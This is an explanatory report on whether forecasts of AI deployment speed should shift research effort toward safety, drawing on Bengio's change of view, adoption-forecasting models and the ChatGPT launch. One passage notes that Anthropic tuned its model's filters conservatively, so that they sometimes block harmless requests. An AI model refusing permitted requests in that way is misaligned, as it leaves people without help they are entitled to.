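# How Forecasts of AI Deployment Speed Should Affect the Split Between Capabilities and Safety Research

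## The question and the terms it uses

Capabilities research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, whether through people's misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Universities, companies and governments divide money, computing power and people between the two. They might change that division in response to forecasts of how soon a new kind of system will exist, how soon outsiders will be able to use it, and how quickly it will spread. The practical question is whether such a forecast is a good reason to move effort from capabilities to safety, and at least one prominent researcher has answered it about his own career.

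Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Today's chatbots depend on this method, which trains large neural networks on data. According to Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, Bengio told the BBC in a May 2023 interview that he would have prioritised safety over usefulness if he had known how rapidly AI would develop.

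### Bengio's change of mind

The interview became famous for a different line, "You could say I feel lost", which Pringle (2023) attributed to Bengio in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*. The BBC's own headline also described him as "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, Bengio denies ever having said this to the BBC or anyone else. He remembers saying that the situation is emotionally hard for people who have built a career around bringing something useful to society. The quotation and the denial can't both be right. The denial doesn't cover the remark about safety and usefulness, but Landymore only paraphrases that remark, so the essay is the better guide to what Bengio thought.

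Before 2023, he writes there, he thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Because he thought human-level AI was so distant, he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before any danger arose. He also thought AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. He had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument and was glad that somebody was studying the problem, but he carried on with his own work.

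Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, the stronger successor, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, and as far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had spent more than two years on a method for closing the remaining gap in reasoning. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July, gives the old range as a few decades to a century and the new one as a few years to a couple of decades, which is a shift of about the same size.

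Bengio's reasons all concern what ChatGPT could do. The chatbot gained users very fast, but he cites no user figures, and he could have drawn the same conclusion if OpenAI had shown the system only to a few hundred researchers. So the best-known case of a researcher wishing he had known the pace of AI is about a capability forecast. In his Senate testimony, Bengio does cite adoption, giving the unprecedented "pace of development, deployment and adoption" as a reason for governments to act at once.

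Bengio's later accounts make the 2023 remark harder to take at face value. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that motivated reasoning led him to play down his colleagues' warnings for years, because he could not face the thought that his work might do harm. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he again says that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated, but adds that he took the safety arguments seriously only once he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. An accurate forecast in 2015 might have changed what he worked on, but it would have had to overcome the same resistance that Russell's book failed to overcome.

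### Three dates that come apart

"How fast AI develops" can refer to several things. *Capability arrival* is the date at which a system with a given ability first exists, even if only its developer can use it. *Release* is the date at which the developer makes the system available to outsiders. *Adoption*, or diffusion, is the spread of a released technology among people and organisations, and the depth of their use. *Deployment speed* is the time from capability arrival to widespread use, including both the wait for release and the spread afterwards. Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "deployment" to mean making a finished system available, and divides this into internal deployment, for the developer's own use, and external deployment, for customers or the public.

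Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided an example in 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), about 150 organisations received a preview of its Mythos model in April. The capability therefore existed by April, and presumably earlier, since a developer has to train and test a model before sharing it. Everyone else waited until 9 June, when Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic still routed questions on some topics to a weaker model because it feared misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the version with some of those safeguards lifted. A model can thus have one release date for its ability to write ordinary software and a later one, or none, for its full ability to attack computer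 networks.

Widespread use takes even longer, and the delay varies by field. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. AI systems for healthcare that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

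The dates matter because different dangers start at different times. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies was that they stop designing the next generation of AI with AI systems they cannot trust. That danger begins inside the company at capability arrival, even if no customer uses the system. Outsiders can misuse a system only after it is released or stolen. Harm that grows with the number of people who rely on a system follows adoption. Even a perfectly accurate adoption forecast would therefore not help anyone decide how urgently to work on the danger of AI designing AI.

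Capabilities research and safety research overlap more than their definitions imply. Bengio now works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that learns to judge what is probably true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He proposes it as a safety measure, but he told Wiblin that it might also be more capable than its rivals. LeCun, in remarks that Pringle quotes, goes further, arguing that slowing AI research would only deprive people of knowledge they could use to make the technology safer. If he is right, part of any "shift to safety" only changes what the research is called.

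### What has to be true for a forecast to justify a shift

A forecast of deployment speed is a reason to change the split between capabilities and safety research only if the forecast is informative, the value of safety work relative to capabilities work depends on the speed, and researchers can move and get results in time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and thinks fast and slow deployment equally likely. It would put 20 people on safety if it were certain of slow deployment and 40 if it were certain of fast deployment. A forecast that raises the chance of fast deployment from 50% to 90% is then a reason to move some people to safety. It would not be a reason if the forecaster would have predicted fast deployment whatever the evidence, if the laboratory wanted 30 people on safety in either case, or if the researchers needed three years to produce anything useful and fast deployment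 took one.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will be deployed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes two positions. On the slow view, regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems are. On the rapid view, sufficiently capable systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own adoption, which would make the history of earlier technologies a poor guide. The review suggests that the dispute may not be settled until far more capable systems face those obstacles in practice. It also describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers'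 misjudgement is a reason for caution about forecasts that rely on users' own reports.

A forecast can be worth acting on even if it is uncertain. Bengio recalls the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard, and told Wiblin that he finds even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable. This is a serious argument for safety research, but it makes the speed forecast nearly redundant. Someone who would already act on a 1% chance would learn little from a forecast that raises the chance from 10% to 50%, except perhaps which safety work to do first.

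LeCun's case suggests that how much deployment speed affects the value of safety work depends on prior beliefs about the danger. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun had shortened his timeline for human-level AI, as Bengio and Hinton had. Yet LeCun opposed slowing research, and he had argued in an earlier article, which Pringle quotes, that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. A forecast that human-level AI is close matters little to someone who thinks the danger is small. Even for someone who thinks the danger is large, fast deployment has opposing effects. It exposes more people sooner, which makes protection more valuable, but it leaves less time to build any. Formal models of timing can make this trade-off precise. Speed may also make safety research easier, because researchers who expect human-level AI soon can study systems close to it. Bengio's old objection that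 nobody could design safeguards for unknown systems is much weaker when human-level AI is expected in 5 to 20 years.

Fast adoption also raises the value of capabilities research, which arguments for shifting effort to safety often overlook. If people take up new systems within months, an improvement that makes those systems more useful starts paying off within months. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a US advisory committee on AI, Bengio (2023) finds plausible Russell's estimate that approaching and passing human-level AI would be worth quadrillions of dollars, but he adds that society gets these benefits only if it also identifies and mitigates the risks. Safety work is also partly a way to encourage adoption, since misuse and malfunctions can erode users' trust and hold adoption back, as Bengio and colleagues note.

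Fast adoption justifies shifting effort toward safety research only if it raises the value of an extra month of safety research by a larger factor than it raises the value of an extra month of capabilities research. If it doubles both, the right split stays the same, though there is a case for hiring more researchers of both kinds.

Bengio told the Senate that human-level AI within five years would be particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need significantly longer than that to mitigate the threats. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build Scientist AI. According to Wiblin, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions, and critics warned that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter. By October, Bengio could report more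 than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, still short of that cost. A faster forecast strengthens the case for having protection, but it also gives less reason to expect that research started today will provide it in time.

Some safety work produces results much sooner. Anthropic says it tuned the filters on Fable 5 conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests as a result. A forecast of fast deployment may be a better argument for this kind of work than for developing a new theory of how to train honest models.

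### Who is deciding

The same forecast can justify a shift for one decision-maker and not for another, because they control different things.

A single researcher controls almost nothing except their own time, and changing jobs won't affect how fast AI is deployed. Hinton, whom Pringle quotes, consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This is a weak excuse for doing capabilities research, since it is also an argument for leaving. If somebody else will do the work anyway, the world loses little when a capabilities researcher quits, and it gains a safety researcher if they fill a safety post that would otherwise have stayed empty. In his October letter, Bengio asks employees of the leading companies to make this move. He concedes that those who stay have access to information and resources that outsiders lack, so a person can accept his forecast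 and still think they would do better safety research from inside.

Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a leading developer would fall behind its main competitor if it diverted 20% of its staff to an unproven approach and the approach failed. A company already losing might find the gamble more attractive. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, Bengio complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are "locked in a race". But unlike an individual researcher, a company sets its own release dates, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so its view of deployment speed is partly a plan as well as a forecast.

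The whole field, meaning all developers, universities, funders and governments together, could change the speed of deployment as well as the split. If every developer delayed a release, none would fall behind the others. Bengio was addressing the whole field when he asked the Senate for investment on the scale of the space programme. But nobody decides for the field, and three years later Bengio wrote that safety research had lost priority and that he did not expect enough regulation in time. A forecast might be an excellent reason for everyone to shift together without being enough reason for any one company to go first.

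## How accurate forecasts of technology adoption have been

A forecast of deployment speed can justify moving researchers between capabilities and safety work only if it is more accurate than a guess. Generative AI is too new to have much of a forecasting record, but people have been forecasting the spread of mobile phones, solar panels and other technologies for decades, and a few researchers have checked how accurate those forecasts were.

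### The S-curve and the Bass model

A successful technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a chart of its users over time looks like a stretched S. The simplest equation for this shape is the logistic curve. While users are few, their number grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. Growth then slows as the number approaches a ceiling, the total number of people who will ever adopt. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), which applies the curve to power generation, describes a way to check whether adoption follows it. The ratio of users to people who have yet to adopt grows exponentially throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. However, calculating this ratio requires already knowing the ceiling.

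In 1969 Frank Bass published a version that separates two reasons for adopting. Some people adopt on their own initiative, and others adopt because people around them have. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that descend from his. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Among those who haven't, the share who adopt at time t, per year, is

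p + qF(t)

where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. The people still to adopt make up 1 − F of the total, so the whole market grows at the rate

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

At the start, F is close to zero and nearly all adoption comes from p. As F rises, imitation drives most adoption, until too few people who haven't adopted remain to sustain the pace. New adoptions per year peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

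Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. Then q/p is about 12.7, its natural logarithm is 2.54, and dividing by p + q, which is 0.41, puts the peak at about 6.2 years. By then 46% of eventual adopters have the product. A second product with the same p but double the q, 0.76, peaks at about 4.1 years. After one year the two products have reached similar shares of their eventual users, 3.6% and 4.4%, but after five years they have reached 33% and 66%.

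### Why early sales barely fix the final level

The example assumed that the forecaster knows how many people will eventually adopt. Usually nobody does. Call that number m, so that the number of users is S = mF. Multiplying out the Bass equation gives

dS/dt = mp + (q − p)S − qS²/m.

While S is small, the last term is tiny, so early growth depends almost entirely on mp and q − p. A small market of eager people and a large market of reluctant ones can therefore grow in the same way for years. For example, a market of 100 million people with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 has the same mp and q − p as a market of 200 million with p = 0.015 and q = 0.365.

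| Years after launch | Users if the ceiling is 100 million | Users if the ceiling is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| 3 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 5 | 33 million | 37 million |
| 10 | 81 million | 127 million |

After three years the gap is about 3%, which an ordinary error in counting users could hide.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this difficulty affects S-curves in general, not just the Bass model, because early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually stop the growth. They construct curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point would not reveal where the ceiling is.

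In a gentler test, the researchers also estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first half, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. An average over 500 attempts can be close to the true value even when individual estimates are far off, and a forecaster gets only one attempt. The test also assumed that the curve was logistic. In a real market, the early data come from enthusiasts, who may behave very differently from the majority.

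S-curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate eventual growth. Sandberg and colleagues explain that curve-fitting tends to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will meet resistance early. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that projected a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, also reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse.

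The final level of adoption is also hard to estimate from real data. *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) estimates the ceiling for mobile phones in Slovakia from data up to 2012. One method gives a range of 0.57 to 1.09 phones per person, and another gives 1.09 to 1.89. For solar panels, *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) reports that directly estimating the final market was unfeasible for most of the countries it covers, including China and the United States.

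Forecasters cannot easily tell which curve would improve their forecasts. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models that the literature recommended. They simulated data from known processes and found that a good fit to past data was not enough to identify the right model.

The ceiling becomes clear at around the midpoint. In the worked example, 46% of eventual users already have the product by then, which is late for someone deciding whether to start safety research that will take years.

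### What happened when researchers scored the forecasts

The most useful evaluations count a forecast as a success if the event happens early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would appear in 2000 was a success if the technology appeared between 1997 and 2003.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, the success rate was 38–39% at horizons of up to ten years and 14% beyond that. Of the nine attributes Fye and colleagues tested, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones overall, and they were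 better at predicting when an event would happen, which is what forecasts of deployment speed try to predict. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen at all.

The same research group later enlarged the sample to 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which it could check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends again beat those who relied on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess.

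Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether to trust long-range forecasts, commissioned a study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts on subjects from population to spacecraft. The success rate was about 35% overall and 37% for technology forecasts. Accuracy did not fall over longer horizons, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years.

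This is hard to reconcile with the 14% from the earlier study. Success rates may be similar across horizons partly because the scoring rule gives a 25-year forecast a window of fifteen years and a three-year forecast one of less than two. Under this rule, a constant success rate still means the error in years grows with the horizon.

Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low success rate may reflect the quality of that report rather than a weakness of expert opinion in general.

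Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable conclusion. They had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. But they counted a forecast as fully true if, by 2020, anyone in any developed country had a tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it experimentally, even if the technology had arrived fifteen years early. They deliberately left out adoption because armies often put off fielding a weapon until they need it. The 0.76 therefore measures forecasts of what this report calls capability arrival, and is no evidence that anyone can forecast deployment speed. They also did not try to count the technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, which they call a profound limitation.

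Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the difference between predicting that a technology will exist and predicting that it will be widely used. Flying cars existed by 2010 but were not commonplace. Many scored "technology forecasts" predict only that a technology will exist. An exception is TechCast, a long-running project whose forecasters predict the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its validation studies found an average variance of +3/−1 years at ten-year horizons, which would be far more accurate than any of the forecasts above.

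TechCast's result came from its own validation, apparently using expert opinion, and people tend to score well when they grade their own forecasts. The futurist who writes Andy Hinesight gives scores of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Luu graded Kurzweil independently in *Futurist predictions* and gave him 7%. Kurzweil and Luu may not have graded the same predictions by the same standard, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason to check who graded the forecasts behind any accuracy figure.

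Forecasts about computing have been the most accurate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked a panel to judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with accuracy scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. Albright argues that the computing forecasts did better because rising capability and falling cost were already visible trends in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, at least those about what the systems will be able to do.

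These percentages deserve some suspicion. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge, since being right 50% of the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser did not find the comparisons with random guessing in Fye and colleagues or in Mullins convincing.

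Muehlhauser thinks more highly of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgement, in which forecasters gave probabilities for clearly defined outcomes. Their accuracy declined towards chance as horizons lengthened from one or two years to three to five, though by less than he had assumed. But those experts were forecasting elections and economic growth, and nobody has studied forecasts of technology adoption as carefully.

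### Famous misses in both directions

The best-known failure, a forecast that McKinsey supposedly made for AT&T, is too poorly sourced to count as evidence of forecast accuracy. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says McKinsey projected in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000; the actual number was 109 million. The newsletter So What? says the 900,000 was for the whole world. These can't both be right, and the original McKinsey report remains untraced.

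There is better evidence for the direction of the error. According to the trade paper RCR Wireless News, many early forecasters assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever want a mobile phone and expected fewer than a million American subscribers by 1990. In 1993, on the industry's tenth anniversary, analysts joked about those forecasts and then issued new ones that were just as far below what happened. An article by Vanston and Rogers put the number of US subscribers at over 25 million after ten years.

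The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, is often criticised for its solar power projections. For years its main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off, but they kept rising. The IEA's defence is that its scenarios show what would follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. That is fair, but a planner who read them as forecasts would have underestimated installations year after year. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, makes a similar complaint about projections by the US Department of Transportation, objecting less to the initial error than to repeating the forecast after the data had refuted it.

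Driverless cars spread more slowly than some forecasters expected. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. By late 2026 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities, so those who thought the technology impossible were also wrong. Most people still drove themselves, however. Forecasters who saw a working prototype and expected driverless cars to take over early had assumed that people would adopt the technology as soon as it worked.

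A forecaster can at least make such errors easy to find. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) left the original post unedited and began scoring the predictions, which he promised to do every year for 32 years.

### Whether the misses follow a pattern

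Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same over longer horizons. This looks like random error, but it could also come from several mistakes that cancel out across a large sample, as the Bass model shows.

Langrené and colleagues describe a 1994 extension of the model that multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t), which depends on price changes, among other things. If falling prices hold x at 1.5, adoption proceeds 1.5 times as fast, and the peak in the earlier example moves from 6.2 years to about 4.1. Forecasters who overlook a steep fall in a product's price will tend to predict its adoption too late. This fits the IEA's errors on solar panels and early forecasters' errors on mobile phones.

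Infrastructure and regulation can have the opposite effect. In the same model, a missing charging network or permit keeps x close to zero even if demand is high. American regulators did not let the Bell telephone companies offer voice messaging until 1990. Brookings (2016) cites an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that the delay cost $5 billion a year. Forecasters who looked only at demand would have expected the service too early. Driverless cars face both obstacles, since each new city needs mapping, vehicles and often permission.

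Network effects, where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, act through q. They make adoption hard to forecast because q has little effect in the first year but dominates by the fifth. They can also stop adoption altogether. Langrené and colleagues give the example of the Dvorak keyboard, a more comfortable layout from 1932 that never displaced QWERTY, even after computers removed the mechanical reason for QWERTY's arrangement.

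The misses have explanations, but it is less clear whether anyone could have used them in advance. Mullins tried to predict which forecasts would succeed from attributes such as method, horizon, subject and origin, but could not build a model that worked. Neither her attributes nor the nine in the earlier study included price trends, regulatory barriers or network effects. The idea that these three factors cause most of the error fits the famous cases but has not been tested on a proper sample.

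The famous cases are a bad sample for judging how accurate forecasts of technology adoption have been. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts, while writers who think it doesn't list a few very bad ones. People retell a forecast when the error was enormous and the technology turned out to matter. If mobile phones had remained a niche product for executives, nobody would now repeat what McKinsey may have told AT&T. People forget forecasts that were accurate but dull, as well as overoptimistic forecasts for products that failed. This probably makes underestimates look more typical than they are. The same caution applies to ChatGPT's launch, which is famous because it far exceeded expectations.

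The scored samples are also incomplete. Mullins could check only 57% of the forecasts that were precise enough to assess, and the 2012 study checked about half. Scoring also excludes vague forecasts. If people who write precise forecasts also think more carefully, the published success rates overstate the accuracy of the ordinary forecast a manager receives.

### How much error a planner should assume

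It is reasonable to assume that a dated technology forecast has a little under a 40% chance of being off by no more than 30% of its horizon. If a competent forecaster expects a technology in five years, it has that chance of arriving between three and a half and six and a half years from now. The chance of an earlier arrival is roughly 30%, as is the chance of a later one, though the late side is somewhat larger if it includes events that never happen. Good trend data might raise the chance of landing within the range to about half. These rates come largely from forecasts about whether a technology would exist, so a planner who cares about adoption should widen the range further.

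Until growth visibly starts to slow, it is sensible to allow for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction when forecasting the eventual number of users. The Slovak estimates differed by more than a factor of three. If the only evidence is a curve fitted to early sales, the planner should expect the true number to be above the forecast more often than below it.

Collecting more forecasts gives only limited protection against error. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that forecasts made at the same time can fail for the same reason, as many 2015 predictions on a range of subjects did when the pandemic came. Ten forecasters who share an assumption about regulation provide little more protection than one if that assumption is wrong.

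Errors of this size mean that a laboratory should change its staffing less in response to a forecast. The laboratory that would put 40 people on safety for fast deployment and 20 for slow deployment starts with 30 if it thinks both speeds are equally likely and staffs in proportion to the probabilities. If a forecaster who is right nine times out of ten, whether predicting fast or slow deployment, then predicts fast deployment, the laboratory should move eight more people to safety. If the forecaster is right only six times out of ten, it should move two.

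## The ChatGPT launch as a failed adoption forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a "low-key research preview". Some employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an *Atlantic* passage that Willison (2023) quotes on his blog. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

These employees worked for the company that built the product, and they were forecasting only a week ahead. An error this large on a question that looked easy is a warning to anyone who plans research around an adoption forecast.

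### What OpenAI expected

Accounts of the betting differ. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), most guesses in an internal poll fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. On either account, nearly every guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

OpenAI's plans are better evidence of what it expected than an office bet, which is partly a joke. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said on the podcast BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free because it was a demo that OpenAI meant to wind down after a month. He told The Verge that he would not have launched it just before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event in January 2023 that he had expected "one order of magnitude less of everything" (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*).

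OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. The company turned to specialised chatbots for professionals, but it lacked the data to train them and came back to the general one almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes*, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a *New York Times* column in which Kevin Roose reports that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. In mid-November they gave staff two weeks to release theirs. Some employees doubted it would succeed. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days.

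Some of this modesty may be hindsight, since people like to say their successes were unexpected. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, though not a mainstream one. But the plan to close it after a month is hard to explain if anyone in charge expected a million users in the first week.

The low guesses were also more reasonable than they now look. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that Instagram took 61 days to reach a million users, Facebook 331 and Twitter 670, and these were apps that succeeded. The closest precedent was OpenAI's own image generator, DALL-E, which more than 3 million people had used by December 2022, according to Grant and Metz in the *New York Times*. If most of them arrived after the release of DALL-E 2 that summer, it gained very roughly 150,000 users in an average week, though OpenAI restricted access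 for part of that time. A forecaster who started from DALL-E would have beaten the betting pool, but not by much. The main mistake was dismissing a million users as absurd, since Instagram's Android version had passed that number on its first day.

### Where the 100 million figure comes from

The million-user figure comes from tweets by OpenAI's leaders, who could see the company's records but also had a product to promote. Altman, at least, doesn't seem to have wanted to boast. According to Roose, he asked Brockman to delete a December tweet saying that ChatGPT had reached two million users.

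An even more famous figure, 100 million users within two months, is much less well supported. It spread through Hu's (2023) Reuters report, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, which covered a research note from the investment bank UBS. UBS had relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic and put ChatGPT's average at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. Neither the Reuters report nor Similarweb's own account, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, explains how UBS got from 13 million daily visitors to 100 million monthly users. The two figures are consistent if the average user visited on four days that month.

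A later estimate suggests that UBS was, in effect, counting visitors. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* reported 153 million unique visitors for February and 62.5% more visits than in January. If people visited equally often in both months, January had about 94 million visitors, which is close to UBS's estimate. A visitor is anyone who opens the site, including people who saw only the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, and someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may count twice.

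Two people who knew OpenAI's own figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, and about five million visits a day. Similarweb estimated 616 million visits in January, or about 20 million a day. Both sets of numbers imply that each user visited five or six times a month, so the disagreement is mainly about total traffic. In a February post, Willison (2023) called the insiders' figure much more reliable, because Similarweb extrapolates from people who have installed certain browser extensions. He is probably right, although the insiders were anonymous and may not have been counting active users. The evidence supports the claim that tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT by February 2023, but not that 100 million had.

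Korzekwa says ChatGPT's growth was not a record. UBS said only that it could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster, and news reports turned this into a claim that ChatGPT had set a record. Pokémon GO, a mobile game from 2016, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days. Downloads aren't the same as monthly users, but the difference in speed is large. The game also had months of publicity before its release, while Korzekwa could find none for ChatGPT.

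Forecasting remained difficult after the launch. Financial documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected that OpenAI's revenue would top $1 billion in 2024, but by December 2024 The Verge was describing ChatGPT alone as a $4 billion business. Extrapolating ChatGPT's traffic would have produced a large error in the other direction. Carr reported that visits grew 3.4% a day over the month to early February. At that rate, they would have reached about 3.5 billion a day by the end of June. Instead, traffic fell by 9.7% in June, according to Similarweb estimates reported by Fortune (2023).

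### Why so many people came

Better technology explains surprisingly little of ChatGPT's mass adoption. Jan Leike, who then led the OpenAI team working on making AI do what its users want, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors. The capabilities therefore existed, and were available to developers, long before mass adoption. Bengio, whom ChatGPT alarmed, was reacting largely to abilities that were already there. Benchmark scores would have given a forecaster no reason to expect anything special in December 2022.

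OpenAI had changed the model in one respect, by training it further on conversations. Its researcher Liam Fedus said this had a big positive effect, and Schulman thought the model was better at inferring what people wanted. The improvement largely didn't show up on benchmarks. Insiders could see it, but they may have been too used to the models to judge it well. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff work on these models so much that they forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

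The chat window plausibly helped ChatGPT succeed, but it was clearly not enough, though it is the most popular explanation. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI research scientist quoted by Fortune (2025), said that people previously had to build their own windows and much else, which drove away non-experts. But BlenderBot was also a chatbot, and OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. Before the launch, OpenAI gave its prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus recalls that only about 10% of them used it every day.

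ChatGPT was also free, and people needed only a web browser and an account. The effect of either factor on adoption is hard to estimate because OpenAI never launched a paid-only version or one that was awkward to set up. The $20 subscription introduced in February doesn't provide that comparison, since the free version remained available.

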